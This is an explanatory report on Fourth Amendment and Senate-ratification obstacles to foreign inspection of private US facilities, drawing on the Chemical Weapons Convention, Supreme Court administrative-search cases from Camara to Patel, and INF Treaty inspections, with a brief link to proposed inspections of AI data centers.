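# United States Constitutional and Senate Obstacles to Foreign Inspection of Private Facilities

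## Why treaty inspections raise a constitutional question

Some arms control treaties are enforced through foreign inspection of private facilities, in which inspectors from an international body enter privately owned factories, laboratories and other sites to check compliance. Such inspections face two constitutional obstacles in the United States. The Fourth Amendment limits the government's power to search private property, and Article II allows the President to make a treaty only when two thirds of the senators present agree. Much of the American experience with these inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens both military sites and civilian chemical plants to inspection. People who propose limits on AI training also want inspectors in data centers, because rival governments will not trust one another's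 statements about how the chips there are being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prohibit the largest training runs, track the specialized chips they need, and at first give inspectors continuing physical access to those chips.

### A refusal at the gate

Thiodiglycol is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, but a chemist can turn it into mustard agent in one step, so the Chemical Weapons Convention covers it. Suppose that a company in Louisiana makes fifty metric tons of it a year and has reported this to the government, as the law requires. The Technical Secretariat, the staff of the treaty's organization in The Hague, selects the plant for a routine inspection, which checks the company's reports without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Two days later a team arrives. *The Chemical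 Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper from the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's technology research office, forecast a team of six to ten people: a leader, engineers, an analytical chemist, technicians and interpreters. American officials accompany the team (the Arms Control Association described a plan for hosts from the Commerce Department, the FBI and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency), but the owner refuses to let any of them in.

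In practice the owner would probably have refused earlier. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts these inspections and requests consent in its notice to the plant. Under BIS's *Part 716*, the current rules for routine inspections, BIS will seek a warrant if the owner does not agree within four hours. The owner may refuse even if the United States and the organization have signed an agreement on how inspections of that plant will run. Inspectors then cannot enter until a judge issues the warrant, although the United States has promised the other treaty members that inspectors may come in.

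### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment guarantees people security "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also limits warrants, which are a judge's written permission for officials to search. A judge may issue one only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and it must describe "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized". The amendment protects companies as well as individuals, though the Supreme Court gives business premises less protection than homes.

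The Fourth Amendment restrains the American government, but it also applies to visits by the treaty's inspectors, who are international civil servants, because they rely on that government to enter an American plant against the owner's will. Congress supplies the legal authority, federal officials lead the visit, and federal lawyers go to court if the owner refuses. Both the Justice Department and the treaty's critics analyzed the inspections as searches under the amendment.

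The simplest way for inspectors to enter a private facility is with the owner's consent. An owner who agrees to a search gives up the constitutional objection, and the government needs no warrant. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996), Justice Department lawyers told a Senate subcommittee that the department expected consent to settle most cases. Under the BIS rules, an owner who consents opens any area, object or record that the team needs for its task and makes staff available for interviews, with an exception for technology under military export controls.

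If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which authorizes a regulatory inspection without evidence against the particular site. Officials must show that they chose the site under reasonable and neutral rules. For example, a city that inspects buildings for fire safety might select them by age or by the date of the last visit. The judge checks that the inspector did not choose the site arbitrarily or out of a grudge.

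The standard for a criminal warrant is much higher. The government must give the judge sworn facts that show a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. Officials who already suspect a violation and mainly want proof of it need this kind of warrant, even if they call the search an inspection. The Supreme Court has made exceptions to the warrant rule, including one for a few closely regulated industries such as mining.

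### How a treaty becomes American law

The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, but signing does not put it into force for the United States. The President must first send it to the Senate, because the Constitution lets the President make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur", as quoted in FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution*. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block a treaty that the President and most of the Senate want. The Senate gives or withholds consent, sometimes with conditions, but it is the President who ratifies the treaty. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris on January 13, 1993. The Senate consented on April 24, 1997, by a vote of 74 to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). Ratification followed a day later, and the Convention entered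 into force on April 29.

Even a ratified treaty may not require a plant owner to admit inspectors. Some treaties are self-executing, meaning they operate as domestic law at once. Others bind the United States toward foreign governments but have no effect at home until Congress passes an implementing statute. As the Heritage Foundation explains, a legal claim must then rest on the statute, not the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment put parts of the Convention in this second group because its duties fall on governments, not companies. An implementing statute needs only a simple majority, but it must pass both houses, so the House of Representatives, which has no vote on the treaty, votes on how it will work inside the country.

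The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act (the Implementation Act) became law on October 21, 1998, almost eighteen months after President Clinton's administration ratified the Convention in April 1997. During that time, the United States was obliged to the other members to allow inspections but had no statute of its own that compelled private owners to admit inspectors. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) identifies the Implementation Act as the authority for requiring private companies to report on their chemicals and to give international inspectors access.

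### Why a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights

A statute closes that gap, but neither a statute nor a treaty can take away a constitutional right. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which involved two American women who had killed their husbands, both servicemen, at bases in England and Japan. The military tried the women by court-martial, without the jury they would have had in a civilian court. Agreements with the host countries gave American military courts jurisdiction over such crimes, and the government argued that Congress could authorize the trials to carry out those agreements.

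The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the women. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can give Congress or any other branch a power that is "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Article V of the Constitution normally requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states to approve an amendment. If the President and two thirds of the senators present could set aside a constitutional right by treaty, Black reasoned, that would "permit amendment of that document in a manner not sanctioned by Article V", as quoted in Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*.

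Black wrote for only four justices, including himself. Two others agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the women had faced a possible death sentence. The passage on treaties therefore lacked a majority, but its principle has become the usual starting point, and the Justice Department did not contest it when defending the Convention. It is less clear how much the principle restrains the government in practice. In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, the law professor John Yoo cited Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign affairs law, as observing that the Court had never held a treaty provision unconstitutional, and added that the justices had arguably stretched the law in several cases to avoid doing so. *Reid* gives an owner a sound argument against an unreasonable search, but little guidance on which treaty inspections a court would find unreasonable.

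The ruling also does not release the United States from its treaty obligation. If a judge denies a warrant, the other treaty members can still complain that the United States has not delivered the inspection. American courts will not settle that complaint, because under the political-question doctrine they do not decide whether the country has broken a treaty obligation to another nation. The President therefore has to answer to the other members when the Constitution bars an inspection that the treaty requires.

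### What the Convention opens to inspection

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty. It has a 41-country Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, whose staff choose the sites for routine inspections and carry out all inspections. Inspections extend to civilian plants because weapons makers can use ordinary chemical equipment, and nearly all the ingredients have lawful uses in products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Satellite images cannot show whether a plant is using the equipment and ingredients for weapons or for lawful products.

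The Convention sorts chemicals by danger and industrial need. Its three lists, called schedules, range from weapons agents to common industrial chemicals, and a further class covers ordinary organic chemicals that are not on any list. The plant counts below come from the Office of Technology Assessment in 1993, and the inspection thresholds come from the current BIS rules.

| Class | Examples | Yearly amount above which a declared site is open to routine inspection | American plants, 1993 estimate |
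|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: agents and final ingredients with little or no commercial use | Mustard agent, sarin, VX, ricin | 100 grams | A few drug companies |
| Schedule 2: ingredients and toxic chemicals with low to moderate commercial use | Thiodiglycol, the hallucinogen BZ | 10 kilograms, 1 metric ton or 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 200 to 300 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 200 metric tons | About 1,000 |
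| Other organic chemicals | Carbon compounds outside the schedules, with exceptions such as pure hydrocarbons and explosives | 200 metric tons | At least 10,000 |

Owners must declare plants that handle more than certain amounts of chemicals, and routine inspections take place at declared sites. Inspectors examine the equipment, may take samples, and compare the plant's records with its reports. An inspection can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site or an ordinary organic chemical plant.

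Routine visits would miss a weapons program at an undeclared site, so the Convention also allows challenge inspections, which any member can demand when it suspects another of a violation. The demand can name any location, and *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) stressed that this includes private businesses and homes. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a demand within twelve hours, by a three-quarters vote, if it finds the demand frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Otherwise, according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, the United States gets twelve hours' warning before the team lands at Washington Dulles airport. BIS's rules for these visits, *Part 717*, limit the inspection to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. An owner who refuses can again expect the government to go to court, this time for a criminal warrant, but the accusing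 country's best evidence may be secret intelligence that it does not want an American judge to see.

The negotiators anticipated this difficulty. At American insistence, they wrote into the rules on challenge inspections that a country grants access "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may have" on property rights, searches and seizures. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that if the Fourth Amendment blocked such an inspection, the United States would still fully comply with the treaty. Yoo thought the clause much less clear, and a government may not use it to conceal a violation. The rules for most routine inspections contain no such clause. The Office of Technology Assessment noted the odd result that routine inspections, which are less intrusive and take place at plants their owners have already reported, were in this respect harder to reconcile with the Fourth Amendment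 than challenge inspections.

### The estimate of 10,000 sites

The figure of at least 10,000 plants is rough. The Office of Technology Assessment took its plant estimates from a December 1992 interview with Sigmund Eckhaus, a consultant to the government's arms control agency, and did not separate plants that would only file reports from plants that inspectors could visit. Yoo later repeated the number as a count of sites that qualified for inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*, which argued for ratification, put the total much lower, at about 2,000 companies, of which about 1,800 would do little more than tick a box on a form. A later legal advisory, FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported a government estimate of about 3,000 manufacturers in the ordinary organic class. The figures differ partly because some count companies and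 others count plants, and one large chemical company can own more than 150 plants.

Few of these plants would ever be inspected, because the Convention caps routine visits to Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical sites at a combined 20 a year in any one country. Based on the 1993 figures, a given plant would have roughly a 1 in 550 chance of a routine visit each year. The Office of Technology Assessment still expected a handful of owners to refuse entry because so many were subject to inspection, and it warned that their lawsuits could delay the treaty's operation and seriously embarrass the United States.

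## Supreme Court rules on searching businesses, 1967 to 2026

The Supreme Court developed its rules on business inspections in cases about ordinary domestic regulation, starting with two decisions on June 5, 1967. A plant owner who challenged a treaty inspection in court would therefore argue from cases about apartments, warehouses, quarries and junkyards. Before the 1967 decisions, cities could generally inspect without a warrant. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Court had upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of a homeowner who refused to let a health inspector in without a warrant.

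### Warrants without suspicion

*Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) arose from a routine annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building. The manager told the housing inspector that a tenant named Camara was living in the back of his ground-floor unit, and the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow anyone to live on that floor. Inspectors asked to enter on three different days without a warrant, and Camara refused each time. The city charged him with refusing an inspection, a crime that carried up to six months in jail and a $500 fine.

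The Court ruled that the city could not convict the tenant. The majority in *Frank* had thought that health and housing inspections raised little Fourth Amendment concern because the inspector was not looking for evidence of a crime. Justice Byron White replied that it would be strange to give full protection only to people suspected of crimes, and that cities enforced their housing codes with criminal penalties anyway. He also objected that the old system left too much to the inspector, since occupants could not tell whether the code required an inspection, how far the inspector could look, or whether the city had authorized the visit. Under the San Francisco ordinance, the tenant could challenge the inspector only by refusing and risking a conviction. A judge could check all three points without reconsidering the city's decision to inspect the area.

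The Court rejected Camara's other argument, that inspectors should need reason to believe that his own unit broke the code. White reasoned that probable cause depends on the purpose of the search. Police looking for stolen goods cannot reasonably search a whole city, so they need evidence that the goods are in a particular building. A city enforces a housing code to prevent fires and epidemics everywhere, and many hazards, such as faulty wiring, cannot be seen from the street and are sometimes unknown to the occupant. Specialists agreed that only routine inspection of all buildings would work. Such inspections also had a long history and intruded less than a search for criminal evidence. White therefore allowed judges to issue warrants, later called administrative warrants, under standards for selecting buildings that can be based on the condition of a whole area.

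The ruling still let officials enter without a warrant in an emergency, for example to seize spoiled food or enforce a quarantine. In other cases, White expected them to ask for entry first and seek a warrant only if refused. BIS follows the same order at chemical plants.

On the same day, in *See v. Seattle* (1967), the Court extended the rule to businesses. The owner of a locked warehouse had received a suspended $100 fine for refusing to admit a fire inspector on a city-wide canvass. White compared the inspector's entry to an administrative subpoena, an agency's written demand for a company's records. Such a demand must be limited, relevant and specific, and the company can have a judge review it before facing a penalty. White saw no reason to protect an owner less against a physical entry than against a demand for papers. Officials therefore need a warrant to enter the parts of a business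 that are closed to the public, unless the owner consents. White did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a company opens or sells a product, and left challenges to them for later cases.

Justice Tom Clark, writing for three dissenters in both cases, thought the new warrants were a pretense. He predicted that cities would print them in pads of a thousand with a blank for the street number. He also expected many more refusals. San Francisco, which required people to admit inspectors, had fewer than ten refusals in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 visits, or about one in six. Portland's rate probably overstates how often people would refuse under *Camara*, because an occupant who refuses can then expect the inspector to return with a warrant. Clark's prediction about the paperwork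 was closer to correct, because the judge's review is light by design and an agency with a written selection plan should usually pass it.

### Exceptions for liquor and guns

Three years later the Court recognized an exception in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Federal agents had searched a caterer's premises without a warrant under the liquor tax laws. The Court ruled against the government because Congress had set a penalty for dealers who refused entry but had not authorized agents to enter anyway. But it also held that Congress had broad power over inspections in the liquor trade, which the government had long supervised closely.

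The government won the next case, *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A city police officer and a Treasury agent had inspected a pawnshop whose operator held a federal license to sell sporting guns. Federal gun control was much newer than liquor control, but the Court upheld the inspection for two other reasons. A dealer who accepts a license knows that inspectors will examine his records and stock, so he can expect little privacy. Inspections also deter illegal sales only if they are unannounced and perhaps frequent, so a warrant requirement could easily defeat them. Lawyers came to call this the *Colonnade-Biswell* doctrine, as the Court noted in *New York v. Burger* (1987).

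### Workplaces and mines

The Labor Department then tried to apply the exception to almost every employer in the country. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let its inspectors enter workplaces and did not expressly require a warrant. In September 1975 an inspector came to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. He told its president, Bill Barlow, that no one had complained and that the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow kept him out of the employees' area. By January 1976 the department had a court order, but Barlow refused again.

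The Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). White, again writing for the majority, noted that British customs officers had used general warrants to search merchants' premises before the Revolution. Resentment of those searches helped produce the Fourth Amendment, so he saw no sense in excluding businesses from its protection. Liquor and gun dealers had chosen trades with a known tradition of close supervision, but an ordinary employer had not. The department argued that a 1936 law on wages and hours had long accustomed employers to federal oversight. White found it unconvincing that this law, which applied to government contractors, had prepared all of American commerce for regulation of working conditions "to the minutest detail".

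The department's better argument was that an owner who turns an inspector away can fix or hide some hazards before the inspector returns with a warrant. White answered that an inspector can obtain a warrant *ex parte*, without telling the owner, and then return unannounced. He also expected most owners to consent. An administrative warrant was enough, and lower courts went on to accept quite simple plans for choosing companies. The U.S. Department of Justice later cited one warrant based on the random selection of a steel company, and another for which officials had chosen types of manufacturers with high rates of injuries that led to lost workdays.

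The Court treated mines differently, holding in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) that the Constitution did not require a warrant for a federal mine safety inspection. The case began in July 1978, when a federal inspector visited quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company to see whether it had corrected 25 earlier safety violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped the inspection and demanded a warrant.

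Justice Thurgood Marshall reached that result by comparing the two statutes. The workplace law covered nearly all employers and let inspectors decide whom to visit and when. The mine law covered a single industry with a notorious accident record. It required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, with return visits to check on violations, and the government published the standards that owners had to meet. An owner would almost certainly know that inspectors would come and what they would look for. Marshall concluded that this regularity was an adequate substitute for a warrant. Congress had also found that mine owners could easily hide hazards if warned of an inspection.

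Quarries were a harder case than coal mines because they had no long tradition of federal regulation. Marshall held that the reach and regularity of the rules matter more than their age. If age alone were decisive, he wrote, inspectors could never enter "new or emerging industries" such as nuclear power without a warrant. The passage is the best authority for extending the warrant exception to a new and dangerous technology, but Marshall assumed that Congress had already written detailed rules for the industry.

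### The *Burger* test

The Court went furthest in a case about a Brooklyn junkyard. On November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's yard, where he took cars apart and sold the parts. They asked for his license and for the "police book" in which state law required him to record vehicles and parts. He said he had neither. The officers then copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked them against a police computer, and arrested him for possessing stolen property. New York's highest court held the inspection law unconstitutional, seeing it as a tool for catching criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

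Justice Harry Blackmun drew the earlier cases together into a test. The business must belong to a closely regulated industry to begin with. Even then, a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if it meets three criteria:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further the scheme.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be a constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant. Owners must be able to learn from the statute that the law authorizes the search and what it may cover, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion, with careful limits on time, place and scope.

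Blackmun listed three criteria, but Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, followed Yoo in telling a Senate subcommittee that the test has five parts, with the substitute for a warrant as the fourth. One can divide the same content into five parts by counting the requirement of a closely regulated industry separately and splitting the limits on time, place and scope from the notice to owners. A claim that an inspection scheme fails "three of five" parts therefore does not refer to Blackmun's three criteria.

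The Court upheld New York's law. Thieves had stolen more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, and junkyards were the main market for stolen vehicles and parts. Stolen goods often moved through a yard quickly, so inspections had to be unannounced. The law allowed inspections only during business hours and limited them to the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered. It dated from the 1970s, but Blackmun treated car dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York City had regulated for at least 140 years. He added that police officers may carry out a regulatory inspection and that finding evidence of other crimes does not make it unlawful.

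Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought the exception for closely regulated industries had left little of the rule requiring a warrant. A dismantler had to register, pay a fee, keep a book, display his registration and admit inspectors, but New York City imposed similar or stricter requirements on bowling alleys, laundries and locksmiths. The government could not use the inspections themselves as proof that the industry was closely regulated. The facts also support Brennan's concern about arbitrary searches, which warrants are largely meant to prevent. The police apparently worked from a list of junkyards that detectives had compiled, and nothing in the trial record explained why they chose Burger's yard that day.

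Pilon attacked the exception itself. He argued that the Fourth Amendment requires a disinterested person to find facts that justify a particular search, and that regular visits under a statute cannot replace that finding. Even Edward Tanzman, a lawyer who supported the Convention and was willing to rely on the exception, called it "ironic" that more intrusive and specific inspection rules should count as better protection for privacy. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's courts declined to follow the *Burger* exception under the state constitution. That ruling limits state officials in New York, but federal inspections there still follow the federal rule.

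### Hotel registers and the limits of the exception

Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Motel owners sued in 2003, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that the subject of an administrative search must normally have a chance of "precompliance review", in which a neutral decision-maker considers the owner's objection before the owner suffers a penalty for refusing. Under the Los Angeles ordinance, police could arrest a hotel operator on the spot for refusing, even if they had already searched the hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing. Sotomayor thought the remedy would burden officials little. An officer could issue an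 administrative subpoena, typically a simple form that requires no suspicion. An owner who objected could ask an administrative law judge to cancel it, and an officer who had reason to expect tampering could guard the register in the meantime. Police who wanted to make a surprise inspection could also get an *ex parte* warrant. Because *Patel* concerned records, officials can use this easier procedure to obtain documents, but they still need the warrant that *See* requires to enter nonpublic parts of a business.

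The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. Sotomayor answered that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels are not dangerous in themselves, and most of the rules they follow, such as those on licenses and taxes, apply to many other businesses. Citing a brief from Google, she added that if such general rules were enough, it would be hard to name a business outside the exception. The ordinance would have failed the *Burger* criteria anyway, because warrantless searches were not necessary and nothing limited which hotels the police could search or when.

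That last objection is hard to reconcile with *Burger*, where the Court upheld a law that set no fixed number of inspections. Sotomayor distinguished the junkyard law because it called for inspections on a "regular basis". Rory Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* (2015), read her opinion as apparently restricting the doctrine. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought a quick look at a guest register was perfectly reasonable, especially since the ordinance did not let police enter any nonpublic area. He added that lower courts had recognized many more than four kinds of closely regulated business, including pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers.

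*Patel* narrowed the exception without abolishing it. To add another industry to the Supreme Court's list, which had four as of June 2015, the government would have to show a serious danger inherent in the business and a body of rules that sets it apart from ordinary commerce. It would then have to meet all three *Burger* criteria. Under *Dewey*, a new industry can qualify, but *Patel* makes it risky to rely on general licensing, tax and safety laws. Lower courts apply the exception case by case, and decisions from 2024 to 2026 may have changed whether particular trades qualify, so an agency would need to check the current law of the federal appeals court for its region.

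### Special needs and badly designed searches

The U.S. Supreme Court has also allowed some searches without a warrant or individual suspicion in settings well beyond business regulation. As it summarized the rule in *Patel*, the government must have "special needs" that make the usual requirements impracticable, and the search's main purpose must differ from general crime control. The Court used this reasoning to uphold drug tests for railway workers in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) and student athletes in *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995). In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), it rejected a hospital's policy of searching patients without consent, a warrant or suspicion.

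Administrative inspections are a kind of special-needs search, and *Patel* still required an opportunity for review beforehand. Calling an inspection a special-needs search therefore does not by itself free officials from a judge's supervision. They must explain why prior review would defeat the purpose of the search, and the Court did not accept as sufficient the general risk that owners might falsify their records.

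The Court can also strike down a search scheme because it is unlikely to work. Georgia required candidates for certain state offices to certify that they had passed a drug test within 30 days before qualifying for the ballot. The Court struck down the law 8–1 in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997). Candidates scheduled their own tests, so any drug user who was not badly addicted could abstain long enough to pass. The Court said the requirement was "not well designed" to identify candidates who broke drug laws and was not a credible deterrent.

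In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Political and Constitutional Issues* (1998), the law professor Ronald Rotunda inferred from *Chandler* that the Court is more likely to reject an intrusive search system if wrongdoers can easily evade it. He used this to criticize the Convention, whose inspectors may not examine personal passenger cars leaving a site. His inference has limits, because poor design was an important reason for the ruling in *Chandler* but not the only one, and few inspection systems catch every violator. Still, the case gives a government good reason to document how each intrusive step would detect or deter a violation.

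### National security

Presidents have claimed the power to search without a warrant for national security. Rotunda quotes Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick's 1994 assertion that the President "has inherent authority to conduct warrantless searches for foreign intelligence purposes", and notes that President Nixon asserted similar powers. The Supreme Court rejected part of this claim in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), which required a warrant for wiretaps aimed at domestic threats. The Court expressly left open what the Constitution requires when the target is a foreign power or its agent.

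The open question probably would not help treaty inspectors much. The claimed power concerns spying on foreign powers and the people who work for them, while in a routine inspection officials help an international body examine an American company openly, by appointment and without suspecting it of anything. Hersey and Ventura considered a national security exception, administrative warrants, close regulation and special needs as possible grounds for challenge inspections, and still expected the Justice Department to have trouble satisfying the Fourth Amendment.

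Courts can instead weigh national security within the ordinary tests. A treaty against weapons of mass destruction would easily meet *Burger*'s requirement of a substantial interest, and it would count toward public need when courts balance that need against private intrusion under *Camara*. But a strong interest does not show that warrants are impracticable, nor does it limit an inspector's discretion. White made a similar point about fires and epidemics in 1967, writing that the importance of an inspection may justify making it, but that whether officials need a warrant depends partly on whether getting one would frustrate the inspection's purpose.

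### Routes to a lawful business inspection

| Route | What the government needs | Main limits | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner's agreement | The owner may refuse and insist on a warrant | *Camara*, *Barlow's* |
| Administrative warrant | A judge's finding that officials chose the site under reasonable, neutral standards | Suitable for routine inspections; no suspicion of the site required | *Camara*, *See*, *Barlow's* |
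| Administrative subpoena | A limited, relevant and specific demand for records | The owner can seek review before any penalty; does not authorize entry | *See*, *Patel* |
| Closely regulated industry | A substantial interest, a need for warrantless inspections, and a statute that replaces a warrant | The Supreme Court had recognized four industries by 2015 | *Colonnade*, *Biswell*, *Dewey*, *Burger*, *Patel* |
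| Special needs | A main purpose other than general crime control, and a reason why ordinary warrant rules are impracticable | Administrative searches still normally require a chance of review; a poorly designed scheme may fail | *Skinner*, *Chandler*, *Patel* |
| Inspection before licensing | A reasonable licensing program | Courts judge each program separately | *See* |
| Emergency | An urgent danger that calls for prompt action | Does not cover most routine inspections | *Camara* |
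| Criminal warrant | Sworn facts that show probable cause to find evidence in a particular place | The warrant must name the place and the things sought | *Camara* |
| National security power | Unsettled for foreign powers and their agents | Domestic security wiretaps require a warrant | *United States v. United States District Court* |

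## Arms inspections in American law, 1958 to 1993

Lawyers were studying foreign inspection of American property before the Supreme Court required warrants for business inspections. In 1958 Louis Henkin, whose later work Yoo cited, published *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*. No arms control agreement yet sent foreign inspectors into American plants, so Henkin imagined one. According to *Henkin*, Stein's (1961) review of the book, the imagined treaty let international inspectors fly over the country, use seismic and acoustic devices, question officials and citizens, and enter private property.

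Henkin concluded that the United States could lawfully join such a treaty and that most of the inspections would be constitutional. Congress would have to regulate the affected industries, but he expected this to be no more burdensome "than control of narcotics, or liquor, or firearms, or filled milk" (milk with vegetable oil in place of the cream). The comparison was only partly apt, because the Supreme Court later made exceptions to the warrant rule for the liquor and gun industries but not for ordinary employers.

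Henkin was more worried about homes. He thought that inspecting a home without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment, but that effective enforcement did not depend on entering homes. He also thought that witnesses could refuse to answer inspectors' questions by invoking the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, so Congress would need to grant some of them immunity from prosecution. Congress would also have to define the inspectors' own legal immunities and protect companies from losses if inspectors abused their access. Henkin cited the failure of Prohibition as a warning that inspections would need support from the public and from state and local officials.

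An international body with direct power over American citizens would raise newer and harder questions. Henkin preferred to make the United States government answerable to that body and let the government regulate its own citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention later took much the same approach, except that international inspectors still enter the plants. Henkin did not think that being foreign would free inspectors from the Constitution. He wrote that the United States could not give foreign officials authority to do what it "could not do through its own officers".

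### Soviet inspectors at American missile plants

These questions became practical with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. In *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties*, the American arms control officials Graham and Ifft (1991) called the treaty the first arms control agreement in force with truly significant on-site inspection.

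Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported in 1987 that Frank Carlucci, a senior Reagan administration official, had said the idea of Soviet inspectors in American production plants was dividing the intelligence agencies. One plan under discussion would have stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country and allowed challenge inspections on two hours' notice.

The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in the other's territory for up to 13 years. The United States wanted to monitor the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. According to the official history reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States opened one of its own plants to Soviet inspectors for reciprocity. This was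 Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987. The Federation's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that it was the only American defense plant under continuous Soviet inspection.

The inspectors at Magna worked at the gates and patrolled the perimeter but could not enter the plant. Hercules and the government had put up a two-mile double fence around 185 acres. Rocket motor production continued inside, and 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles passed in and out each week. Any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by a single road, where the inspectors could stop, measure and weigh it, and examine large cargo. The government's inspection agency trained Hercules employees and managers in security. The agency's director praised the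 company for cooperating after what the Federation of American Scientists describes as a difficult start. The first Soviet team arrived on July 2, 1988, and the last Russian inspectors had to leave by the end of May 2001, as the Deseret News' *Work done, 151 Russian inspectors to go home* reported.

Soviet teams did go inside other American plants. At General Dynamics' Plant 19 in San Diego, they checked that the company had not resumed production of ground-launched cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reported that the company got only four hours' notice of each visit. On July 3, 1988, Pentagon officials telephoned at 3:30 a.m., and the Soviet team landed three hours later.

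Ten inspectors then searched the 1.6-million-square-foot complex with tape measures and scales, but they could examine only objects of the sizes the treaty specified. If they wanted a shipping box opened and the company refused, an American took two photographs with a Soviet camera for the inspection report. This let a private owner refuse part of an inspection without ending it, and left a record the Soviet government could use to pursue the matter later. The Pentagon reimbursed the company's costs.

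### Consent by contract

The official history describes meetings, construction and training at Magna in preparation for the inspections, but mentions neither a warrant nor a contract clause that gave the inspectors access. Graham and Ifft, discussing START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries were then negotiating, thought that the time needed to get a warrant would make an arms control inspection worthless. But virtually all the private sites that START would open belonged to government contractors, so agreement to warrantless inspection could "simply be made a clause in the contract". Such a clause could also have covered Hercules and General Dynamics. Consent is therefore the likely legal basis for the INF inspections of private plants, though the published accounts do not document the terms.

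The Supreme Court had already held in *Zap v. United States* (1946) that a contractor who agreed in his contract to government inspection of his accounts and records had given up his claim to privacy in them. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. If a contract clause covers an inspection, the government does not have to prove that the industry is closely regulated or show a judge how it chose the site.

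The government cannot attach such a clause to every contract, however. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (1992), a report Stockton wrote with Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, concluded that the waiver must be rationally connected to the government's interest. In *Parks v. Watson*, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that a city could not make a developer give up geothermal wells without payment as a condition of buying nearby public land, because the wells had nothing to do with the public purpose of the sale. By the same reasoning, an agency could ask a missile maker to admit missile inspectors, but would have trouble requiring a company with an office furniture contract to admit chemical inspectors.

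The report found no case that upheld a federal license designed to make a broad class of private businesses waive their Fourth Amendment rights. It still recommended a consent clause for contractors and licensees that handled chemicals on the treaty's three schedules or did work involving national security.

Contracts thus avoided the warrant question for a small group of missile makers that depended on government business, but they could not do so for the whole chemical industry. In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), Carnahan cited an estimate that as many as 50,000 American sites might reasonably face a challenge inspection. The industry's main trade association supported a treaty, but Carnahan thought that with so many sites, some owner would inevitably refuse an inspection. The owner might fear losing trade secrets, want to hide an unrelated crime or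 oppose arms control.

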